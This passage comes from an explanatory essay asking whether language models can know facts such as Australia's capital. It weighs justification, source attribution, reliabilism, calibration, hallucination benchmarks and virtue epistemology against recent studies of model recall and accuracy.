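To separate the two routes, Saynova and colleagues asked models about invented people, about whom the models could not have stored any facts. If a model confidently places an invented person with a Korean-sounding name in South Korea, it is using the name. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. As examples of real recall, they chose correct, confident answers about well-known subjects where no such shortcut was available. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers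 had used to study recall in the model GPT-2 XL. They estimated that 510 of its correct answers probably relied on shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

The routes also looked different inside the network. Saynova and colleagues scrambled the network's activity for the subject's name, then restored it piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. For recalled facts, the middle perceptron layers mattered most, at the last token of the name. For guesses and shortcuts, late perceptron layers at the end of the prompt were critical. So the network can produce the same answer, "Sweden", through quite different processes.

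They tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, which are now old, but recent models can still use names in this way. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash classified people by their names. It did as well with surnames missing from the 2010 US Census list as with listed ones, so it can't have been relying on famous names alone.

The Canberra answer is less open to this suspicion, because the obvious shortcut of naming the country's largest or most famous city would give "Sydney". A model that consistently says "Canberra" has probably stored the fact, though that alone doesn't give it a justification.

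### Must a knower have access to its reasons?

Many philosophers, called internalists, hold that a justification has to be available to the person whose belief it supports. If someone asks the woman with the atlas why she thinks the capital is Canberra, she can think for a moment and say that she read it there. Externalists think a belief can be justified by facts the believer can't identify, such as the reliability of the process that produced it.

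Fierro and colleagues list several things that might serve as a model's justification: the text it was trained on, the sources it cites, the reasoning it writes out, and its confidence.

The training text is the closest thing a model has to the atlas. It contains many pages that call Canberra the capital of Australia, and researchers have methods for estimating which pages influenced an answer. These methods would help with Lindgren, because a model that had only seen many Swedish surnames would not have based its answer on any page about her birthplace. But the model cannot consult those pages when it answers, and it usually has no record of which ones influenced it. If justification requires access to the evidence, the training text explains why the model says "Canberra" but does not give the model a reason to say it.

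Cited sources provide better justification. A model with a search engine can quote the Australian parliament's website, so the user and the model can both inspect the reason in the conversation. But models sometimes invent citations, so the source must exist and support the answer. The answer should also depend on the source. A model might produce "Canberra" from its weights and find a page afterwards, as students do when they write an essay first and add the footnotes later. A student who reads the page before adding the footnote still gains a good reason, and it seems fair to say the same of a model.

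Written-out reasoning can justify an answer that the model works out, such as the number of days between two dates. But a model has to recall the capital of Australia. It can write that Canberra was chosen as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, which is true and fits the answer, but it could have stored that story without using it to reach the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the written steps and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the steps may still be a good argument, but they aren't why the model gave the answer.

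Confidence alone is a poor justification, because people can be confident for no reason. It is more useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. A calibrated model that is 99 per cent confident in "Canberra" is very probably right. But this shows only that the model is reliable, and an internalist will ask whether it has any grounds for trusting its own confidence.

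A believer's confidence should also depend on the quality of the evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both since superseded. Some of the evidence was right by luck, such as a faulty solution to a maths problem that happened to end in the correct number. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on these problems was 0.74 without help, 0.998 with a correct solution and 0.988 with a faulty one, so its confidence hardly depended on whether the working was sound. GPT-4o did better, as its confidence rose from 0.924 to 0.991 with a correct solution and fell to 0.83 with a faulty one.

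### Can a model tell where its answer came from?

If a user pastes in an article about Canberra and then asks for the capital of Australia, the model could take the answer from the article or from its weights. A person can often tell whether they knew the answer before reading the article, and several studies from 2026 bear on whether a model can too.

The answer "Canberra" looks the same whether it came from training or from the prompt. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared the internal activity of nine models with and without a document in the prompt, and tried to tell from the difference whether the document had been in the training data. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, their method would pick out the first 71 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 55 to 60 per cent for methods that use only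 the probability the model assigns to the text. But a model can take its answer from the prompt even when the document was in its training data, and Yu and colleagues do not claim to identify the source of any single answer. The passages they treated as outside the training data dated from after February 2018, so models released in 2024 may well have been trained on many of them.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested more directly where a model's answers come from. They gave three small models some passages with a name removed that the model could recall, so that it had to use its weights, and others containing a name it couldn't recall, so that it had to use the passage. A probe trained on the models' internal activity distinguished the two cases with a score of up to 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers that saw only the text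 scored about 0.65. The activity therefore carries information about the source of the answer. But the probe reads that information from outside, much as a brain scan might show whether someone is remembering or reading, and the result doesn't show that the model itself can use it.

To test that, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, showed four models a one-sentence document and asked them a question, such as what the capital of France is. If the document claimed that the capital was Tokyo, the model answered "Tokyo", because it had been instructed to follow relevant documents. If the document was about snow on the hills, it answered "Paris". They then asked the model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. In nearly every condition, the models gave both the expected answer and the expected source in at least 92 per cent of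 runs.

A model could name the source of its answer without any trace of how it had answered, by rereading the document or checking whether the answer fitted its stored facts. Afendulev and colleagues ruled out both as full explanations by editing the internal results that a network keeps for the earlier part of a conversation. When they deleted or replaced the document's results after the model had answered, the reported source never changed. When they copied the results for the question and answer between two runs that differed only in the document, the reported source switched every time. The report therefore depends on something left behind when the model produced the answer, much as a person may remember having just read something.

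This is the best evidence so far that models have some access to the source of their answers, but it is limited. Afendulev and colleagues edited only runs in which the model had already reported the expected source, so the perfect switching rate does not measure how accurate such reports usually are. The trace may also record only that a supporting document was present. When the document correctly stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models named the document as their source, although they had also stored the fact and could have answered from memory.

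Models can also misidentify who supplied a word. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. The models always recognised their own words when asked immediately. When asked after a series of pairs, without feedback, they recognised only 38 per cent of their own words, compared with 76 per cent of the user's. They tended to attribute their own words to the user, and people make a similar mistake in such experiments.

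If a model could report its sources perfectly and were asked how it knows the capital of Australia, it would say that the answer came from its own knowledge. A person who replies "I just do" to the same question means roughly the same thing. An internalist would not accept either answer as justification.

### Forgotten lessons and other people's word

Most people who know the capital of Australia learned it from a teacher, a parent or a quiz show, and can no longer say which. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. If justification requires being able to produce the original reason, these people have lost their justification, and with it their knowledge, even though they can still name the capital. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion.

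One reply is that memory preserves justification. The adult was justified when her teacher told her, and she remains justified as long as she retains the belief and has no reason to doubt it. Another reply is that she now has a different reason. She seems to remember that the capital is Canberra, and her memory for such things has usually been right. The second reply could apply in part to a network, because a model can output a similar reason, that it was trained on a great deal of text and that models like it rarely get capitals wrong. The first reply applies only if the network had a justification to begin with.

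The pupil's original justification was her teacher's word. Philosophers call this testimony, and a large part of what anyone knows depends on it, including their own date of birth. David Hume thought we may trust testimony only because experience has shown us that people are usually right. Thomas Reid thought we may trust it unless we have a reason not to. Hume's view makes it hard to justify a seven-year-old's trust in her teacher, whose record on capitals she has never checked. Both views assume that the listener understands what she is told.

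People can also be wrong about their reasons when they feel sure of them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) includes many examples, among them the shoppers who picked the right-hand pair of stockings and never mentioned its position. In another, people memorised a list of word pairs. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They rarely mentioned the list, and said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, and that they explain their responses with theories about what would plausibly have caused them.

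The detergent case is close to a model's because in both cases something in the recent context affects what comes to mind and the explanation leaves it out. But *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be right that one pair seemed softer to her and wrong only about why. Being wrong about why a brand came to mind is also different from being wrong about one's evidence for a fact. A woman who read "Canberra" in an atlas five minutes ago can normally report that correctly.

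It would therefore be unfair to deny that a network has justification just because it can't name the page that taught it about Canberra or sometimes misreports how it reached an answer. The more serious doubt is whether training gave it a justification the way a lesson gives one to a pupil.

### Cappelen and Dever's reply

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) reject the objection that a language model has no senses and therefore no evidence, justification or knowledge. They begin from the fact that ChatGPT is good at answering questions. They say the obvious explanation is that it knows a lot, and that a sceptic has to give us a reason to abandon that explanation.

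They deny that models lack contact with the world, arguing that a model is in contact with its training text and the text is in contact with the world. They compare the text to gloves worn to get a better grip. They also note that ChatGPT can often give reasons for its answers. When they asked whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it pointed to the band's abrasive sound, the bands it inspired and its place in the New York art scene.

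Sometimes a network's evidence is plain. If you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and then ask what colour it is, your testimony is its evidence. Its evidence that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia is less clear. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training text counts as testimony, because a network in training doesn't yet understand English. A trained model also knows things that were not in its training text and rejects some of what was in it.

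Cappelen and Dever suggest instead that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way is itself evidence for the model. They compare this inclination to English speakers' feeling that one nonsensical sentence is grammatical and another isn't. Speakers have this feeling long before they can explain it. They got it from exposure to a great deal of English, and it is good evidence about what is grammatical. In the same way, a model's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" could be its evidence about Mongolia, rather like seeing that something is so. Cappelen and Dever allow that the differences between how speakers and models are trained might matter, and that the inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

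The comparison with grammar is weaker than it looks. What is grammatical in English depends on how English speakers talk, so exposure to their talk is exposure to the facts themselves. The capital of Australia doesn't depend on what people write about it, and would still be Canberra if every web page gave it as Sydney. A model's inclination to write "Canberra" is therefore direct evidence only of what people write. It is also good evidence about Australia, because people mostly write the truth about capitals. A model's inclination would be much worse evidence on a subject where people write a popular mistake more often than the truth.

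The proposal also makes justification easy to have. A model that outputs "Sweden" because of a surname is inclined to output "Sweden", so it would have evidence of where Lindgren was born. That isn't absurd, since the surname is some evidence. But a model could have this kind of justification for a correct answer and still not know it, so Gettier's problem would remain.

Cappelen and Dever may also dismiss testimony too quickly. A network understands nothing when training starts, but it can handle English well long before training ends, and it receives much of its text after that point. If a trained model understands English, as they believe, it presumably began to at some point during training. From then on, a page about Canberra could count as testimony to the model, although nobody addressed the page to it. The model would then be like an adult who read about Canberra years ago and forgot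 where she read it. Anyone who says that she still knows the capital would need a different reason to deny that the model does. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that a model understands nothing even after training.

### Five definitions and a platypus

So far the question has been whether a network meets one definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues compare five and suggest how to test a model against each.

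| Their name for it | Someone knows that p if | A test for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true, and she believes p, everything that follows from p and nothing that conflicts with it | the model also accepts whatever follows, such as that Sydney is not the capital |
| j-knowledge (Robert Nozick) | p is true, and she believes it with justification | researchers trace the answer to a text that states it, or the model gives sound reasoning for it |
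| g-knowledge (Timothy Williamson) | p is among the things she knows, and no further analysis is possible | researchers find a part of the network that stores known facts, and this one is in it |
| v-knowledge (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, and she believes it through intellectual virtue, which aims at the truth | the answer comes from text that the model can recognise as reliable |
| p-knowledge (J. L. Austin) | she believes p, and believing it helps her make correct predictions about relevant matters | the model is usually right about related things, such as where parliament sits |

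Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge, unlike the justified-true-belief account, has no separate condition of justification. On his account, knowing something is roughly a matter of tracking it. The knower would not believe it if it were false, and would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. The model in the surname case therefore doesn't know that Lindgren was born in Sweden, because it would have said "Sweden" even if Lindgren had been born elsewhere.

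Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, about platypuses to show how the definitions can give different results. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals, so they concluded that the model did not tb-know that platypuses are mammals. The model did meet the definition of j-knowledge, because when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed warm blood, hair and milk and explained that platypuses are mammals despite laying eggs. It also met the definition of p-knowledge, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

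Many people would fail this test. Someone who says that mammals don't lay eggs usually means that they generally don't, just as someone can say that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't. Read this way, the model's answers do not conflict, and its explanation shows that it could accommodate the exception. The test for j-knowledge is also rather easy to pass, because Fierro and colleagues checked that the steps were correct but not that the model's original answer depended on them. They present the test as a simple illustration and note that a proper one would need many more questions.

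They also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents read a story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and then rated statements based on the five definitions. The virtue definition got the most agreement, from 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists. Justified true belief also got agreement from 57 per cent of the computer scientists, but from only 47 per cent of the philosophers, perhaps because philosophers learn about Gettier as students. The two groups differed sharply only on true belief without justification, which 52 per cent of computer scientists accepted and 49 per cent of philosophers rejected. Both groups mostly rejected the idea that knowledge can't be analysed.

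The groups also differed over language models.

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they have knowledge in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, found the question unclear, thought it had no answer or gave their own answer. Only 22 per cent of philosophers and 7 per cent of computer scientists ruled out knowledge in everything non-human, including animals. So most of the philosophers who said that models know nothing were objecting to something about language models in particular.

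The survey was small, and the 11 per cent of philosophers who said yes were only about six people. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent either profession. The answers about "now" also date from 2024, when few respondents could have used a model that searched the web, checked its first answer against what it found and cited the page.

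## Is being reliably right enough for knowledge?

If people must be able to state their justification for a belief on request, many lack one for things they plainly know. The philosopher Alvin Goldman avoided this problem in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. This view is called process reliabilism. On a simple version of it, a true belief justified this way is knowledge unless it is true by luck, as in a Gettier case.

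According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. In one example, Arthur justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. That belief isn't justified, because his good reasons for it played no part in producing it. Wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, while eyesight, memory and careful reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman left vague how often a process must produce true beliefs to justify them, but the rate can be below 100 per cent and must be well above 50.

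He treated inference separately, because even perfect reasoning can lead to false conclusions from false premises. A conclusion is justified if the beliefs it rests on are justified and the reasoning usually leads from truths to truths.

Goldman's account seems to allow networks to have justified beliefs, because it doesn't require access to reasons or a conscious or humanlike process. Justification on his account also depends on a belief's whole history, so even a forgotten lesson can justify a belief. A network could be justified in a similar way if it learned from mostly accurate text and recalls what it learned. But Sanford Goldberg argues that a speaker's reliability limits how well justified a belief based on their word can be, and the same would presumably apply to a network trained on careless writers' text.

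Under reliabilism, knowledge still requires belief. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a system that would never give a false answer. It has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed list of questions, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It could answer questions about capitals more reliably than any geography teacher, but it would know nothing because it would have no beliefs. So suppose that a language model does believe what it says about capitals.

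### The generality problem

A model correctly gives Ngerulmud as the capital of Palau, a Pacific island country. Suppose that this fact appeared only once in its training text, and that the model has the success rates below, which are invented.

| The answer belongs to this class | Share of the class that is right (invented) |
|---|---|
| answers by this model | 80% |
| answers about capitals | 98% |
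| answers about facts that appeared once in training | 40% |

If justification requires a success rate of 90 per cent, the model's belief is justified when we class it as an answer about capitals, but not when we put it in either of the other classes, even though the model gave only one answer, by one process. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which class should count the generality problem. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee gave the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon. His process could be classed as perception, vision, or seeing a maple in good light, and each has its own success rate. A quiz player who is good at capitals but has seen "Ngerulmud" only once, in a crossword, is in the same position as the model.

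One answer is to choose the class by the psychological process that produced the belief. Wearing green socks while forming a belief doesn't matter, because the socks have no effect on the belief. James Beebe proposes starting with the procedure the mind used and narrowing it until dividing it further would not change the success rate. If the model does much worse on capitals that its training text rarely mentioned, "answers about capitals" is too broad a class for Ngerulmud, and the belief may well count as unjustified. Critics reply that the narrowing may continue until the class contains only this one answer, which would then count as reliable just because it is true.

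Beebe's approach is in some ways easier to apply to networks than to people, because researchers can inspect the procedure a network uses. For example, Saynova and colleagues found that recalling a person's birthplace and guessing it from their surname depended on different layers of a network, so putting those answers in separate classes isn't arbitrary.

Erik Olsson prefers to ask how ordinary people would describe the process. People tend to call a labrador a dog rather than an animal or a labrador, and Olsson suggests that they also choose a description that is neither too general nor too specific when they say how someone formed a belief. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that the viewers largely agreed on which verb described what the characters did. For the quiz player, the verb would probably be "remembered". People may agree less about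 a chatbot, with one user saying it remembered the answer and another saying it made it up.

Goldman later doubted that we need a single correct class. Someone who watches a basketball player sink four shots out of five can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it. This approach works for Canberra, because a good model is very reliable both at capitals and at facts that appear constantly in its training text. It helps less with Ngerulmud, where the plausible classes differ in reliability.

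The choice of which class of questions to measure reliability over also matters in practice. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that in May 2026 the company Forum AI, using its own AI model as the grader, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of the answers four leading chatbots gave to questions about elections. How well the same chatbots answer questions about capital cities is not a good reason for a voter to trust their answers about elections.

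### Facts that appear once in training

A mathematical result gives us reason to expect more errors about rarely mentioned facts. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

Their standard example is birthdays. Nothing else about a person reveals her birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. In the same way, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20 per cent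 of new questions will be about birthdays that never appeared.

The training text mostly gives dates, so a model trained to match it will give dates about as often, even though it could reply "I don't know" to all of these birthday questions. It should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The unavoidable errors are about facts that never appeared in the training text, and we can estimate how many to expect from the number of facts that appeared once.

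The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by *N*. *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the answers it favours with how often those answers occur in the training data. With 100 million examples about birthdays, *s* at 0.2 and *W* at 364, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model will have an error rate of at least 0.18 minus *δ*.

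The proof assumes that every question has one right answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions and always written in the same way. It also assumes that the training data contain no mistakes and that new questions come from the same mix as the old ones. Real text does contain mistakes and states facts in many ways, which Kalai and colleagues expect to cause more errors. But many facts follow patterns that a model can learn, and the theorem doesn't cover those. It also gives no reason to doubt a model's answer of "Canberra", because the training text repeats that fact so often. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong for the same reason.

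The result applies to base models, which have been trained only to match text. Developers could train an assistant to admit ignorance, but assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks used to test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. In May 2025, Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Students have the same incentive to guess on multiple-choice exams, but most people learn outside school that making up facts is embarrassing.

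Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

### How reliable are current models?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong guesses. It asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. In the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68 per cent, and scored 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered only 11 per cent wrongly and declined or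 partly answered the rest. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | just under 5% |
| Declined or partly right | about 10% | about 37% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 76% | about 93% |

The last row is the one that matters to a reliabilist, who asks how many of the beliefs a process produces are true. By that measure Gemini is well ahead, although it answers fewer questions correctly. It resembles a quiz contestant who buzzes only when she is fairly sure. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a wrong answer to only 4 per cent of the questions it failed to get right.

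These figures are weak evidence about capitals, because the October version dropped questions that had become too easy. The benchmark also still rewards some guessing. A right answer gains one point and a mistake loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever a model is more than 50 per cent sure.

A search engine can make a system much more reliable than its weights alone. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test from early 2026 with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, gave false information in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and about 30 per cent with it. Some of the remaining errors were subtle, such as citing a real source for a claim that isn't in it. So we might judge the weights alone and the whole system differently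 on the same question.

Some models are less likely than Gemini 4 Argon to decline to answer. The Open Data Institute sent several models more than 22,000 prompts about British public services, such as how to apply for benefits. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models rarely replied that they didn't know. Most of them were small or are now old, so the finding may not hold for the best current models.

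### Calibration

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still unreliable. For example, it could assign 50 per cent confidence to every answer and be right half the time. Calibration is useful because it lets a user, or the model itself, pick out the reliable answers.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models estimate the probability that their own proposed answers were true, and trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The models trained this way could partly predict their success on new kinds of question, but their confidence was less accurate there.

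Kalai and colleagues explain why base models tend to be calibrated in their sense. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it is trained on. If the model systematically gave too much probability to the answers it ranked highest, scaling those probabilities down would improve its performance, and training would normally have made that adjustment already. Further training to turn the model into an assistant can undo this calibration. OpenAI's tests in 2023 showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. This is old evidence about one model, and developers can also train for calibration, but it is a reason not to assume that an assistant's "I'm sure" is as reliable as a base model's probability of 0.99.

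### What if the capital were somewhere else?

In his 1979 account, Goldman counts successes across many beliefs. Other philosophers look at a single belief and ask what would have happened if things had been a little different. The first half of Nozick's tracking account, now called sensitivity, is the condition that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. Ernest Sosa and others prefer safety, the condition that if the person were to hold the belief, it would be true, or loosely, that she couldn't easily have been wrong.

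To pass Nozick's test, a model that says Australia's capital is Canberra must be one that wouldn't say so if the capital were elsewhere. In 1904 the Australian parliament chose Dalgety, a small town in New South Wales, before changing its mind in 1908. If it had kept to Dalgety, a century of atlases and newspapers would have named that town as the capital, and a model trained on them would answer "Dalgety", so the model passes the test in this case.

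If Australia had moved its capital last month, after the model finished training, the model would still answer "Canberra" and so fail the sensitivity condition. Of the two cases, the one that counts is the smaller departure from the real world, and that is arguably last month's move, because it leaves a century of history unchanged. But then a scientist wintering in Antarctica without a radio fails too, and she would not know the capital even while it is still Canberra. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the case is a better argument against the sensitivity condition than against the claim that the network knows the capital.

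Safety gives a more sensible result. Countries rarely move their capitals, so neither the scientist nor the model could easily be wrong about Canberra, though both could easily be wrong about who holds political office. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that on 15 September DeepSeek said Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model that gave Starmer's name from memory shortly before the handover would have been right, but its answer would not have been safe.

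Several of the chatbots also changed their answers when the facts hadn't changed. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, they said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Even the chatbots' correct answers were therefore unsafe, meaning they could easily have been wrong. A person who wavered between the two years wouldn't know the answer either.

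Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, attributes the difference between old and new changes to how facts reach a model. People corrected atlases and newspapers over many years, and a model trained on the results can inherit those corrections. But new facts cannot enter the weights after training. To detect them, the system needs a live source that is sufficiently independent of what the model already holds. Asking the same model ten times whether the capital has moved does not help, because the answer will be "Canberra" every time. A search engine would help if the system used it and gave new pages priority over old ones. Reynolds is explaining which errors a system can detect and repair, not giving conditions for knowledge. But the argument bears directly on safety, because a belief about who is prime minister is much safer in a system that checks the news before answering.

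Goldman's view faces a related difficulty. Matthew Frise points out that a process can become more reliable over time, as weather forecasting has, so a reliabilist has to say which period counts. A network whose weights stay fixed usually becomes less reliable over time. It can be highly reliable at naming current prime ministers when training ends and much less so two years later, though nothing inside it has changed.

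### Norman and Mr Truetemp

Some philosophers think that reliability alone is never enough for knowledge. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because Norman himself has no reason to think it is true.

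Keith Lehrer's 1990 case of Mr Truetemp is similar. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in Truetemp's head, connected to a device that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea that it is there and never checks his thoughts against an ordinary thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer holds that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees.

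A network that produces "Canberra" from its weights looks rather like Mr Truetemp, because it has no record of the text it learned the answer from. But Truetemp has never had any evidence that he is good at judging temperatures, while a network's training data may well have included text saying that language models are good at naming capitals.

Jack Lyons's reply to BonJour would favour the network further. He thinks a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning together with innate constraints. Eyesight meets this condition, unlike a device implanted by a surgeon. The network learned capitals within a fixed architecture, so its recall of them arguably meets the condition too. A fact that an experimenter edits directly into the weights would be closer to Truetemp's implant.

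Goldman suggested that Norman has some justification but loses it because something else counts against the belief. He also proposed that Norman seems unjustified because people keep a mental list of processes they trust and another of processes they don't, and clairvoyance sounds like something from the second list. This could explain some of the disagreement about chatbots. A user who has caught one inventing court cases may put everything it says on the second list, including its answers about capitals.

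The objections also depend on readers sharing the philosophers' reactions. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found that people were less willing to say a Truetemp character knew the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, such as a chemist who had learned from a leading journal that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas. They were more willing after reading about a clear case of ignorance, such as a man with a lucky hunch about a coin. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not use such reactions as evidence against reliabilism.

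Later experiments with many more readers have mostly failed to find this effect. In one, 1,626 people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the character knew the temperature. The average was between 3.5 and 3.6 whichever story they had read first. Another experiment, which asked for a yes or no, did find an effect. When people read the story alone, 39 per cent said he knew, compared with 57 per cent when they had just read about the coin.

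So reactions to Truetemp are probably fairly stable, but they don't clearly support Lehrer's view that the man doesn't know. The average of about 3.5 leans towards knowledge, and in a version close to Lehrer's wording, about 61 per cent of those who read it on its own said that the man knew. Philosophers may have thought harder about the case than these readers had. Still, the case is a weak basis for denying that a reliable network knows the capital of Australia.

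### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa's account explains why people might be torn about Truetemp. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, for example if one gust of wind blows it off course and a second blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He calls apt belief "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

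Truetemp may therefore have animal knowledge of the temperature, if the device counts as part of his competence, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he has no idea that he is good at judging temperature. We can treat Norman the same way.

If a model gives Sweden as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace because of her surname, it is like the archer helped by the wind. It may be competent at guessing nationalities from names, but Lindgren was her married name, so the answer is right by luck. If a model gives Canberra as Australia's capital because it stored that fact from many accurate pages, the answer is right because of what the model learned. This is a good candidate for animal knowledge, if the model has beliefs at all.

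Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar view. He argues that networks have something like animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge, because they pass on information that people have already justified without having access to the reasons that justify it. He also thinks that they cannot evaluate evidence. That claim is now hard to defend without qualification for assistants that look up a page and correct their answers.

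Hila's standard for reflective knowledge is demanding for people as well. He accepts that people can justify only a fraction of what they believe and have to trust experts for the rest. Sosa's condition is easier to meet. A woman who has forgotten how she learned that Canberra is Australia's capital needs only a well-founded view that she is good at capitals, which she might have gained from years of quizzes.

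A network could meet that condition too, but only if it were right about its own competence because it could judge it. Attaching a modest phrase to every answer would not be enough. The experiments by Kadavath and colleagues are some evidence that models can judge their own competence. More recent evidence is that Gemini 4 Argon tends to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, although a model could achieve part of that by declining anything that looks obscure. However, *KnowRL* (2025) notes that models waver a good deal about the limits of their own knowledge, and Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, says that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether their answers were right or out of date.

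Suppose an assistant is rightly confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia, less confident that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau, and unwilling to name today's prime minister without checking the news. If its confidence varies because it can tell where it is reliable, it arguably has reflective knowledge of Australia's capital. An assistant that gives all three answers in the same tone may have animal knowledge of that capital, but it has shown no sign of reflective knowledge.

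## Is knowing an ability, and is it the network or the user who has it?

On Sosa's account, a belief is knowledge if it is true because of the believer's competence. Some philosophers go further and hold that knowing a fact is an ability. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle said that "know" describes a capacity, while "believe" describes a tendency. A woman who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can answer a quiz question, spot the error in a brochure that puts the federal parliament in Sydney, and address a letter to a senator. Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for a hidden mental act or state behind such performances.

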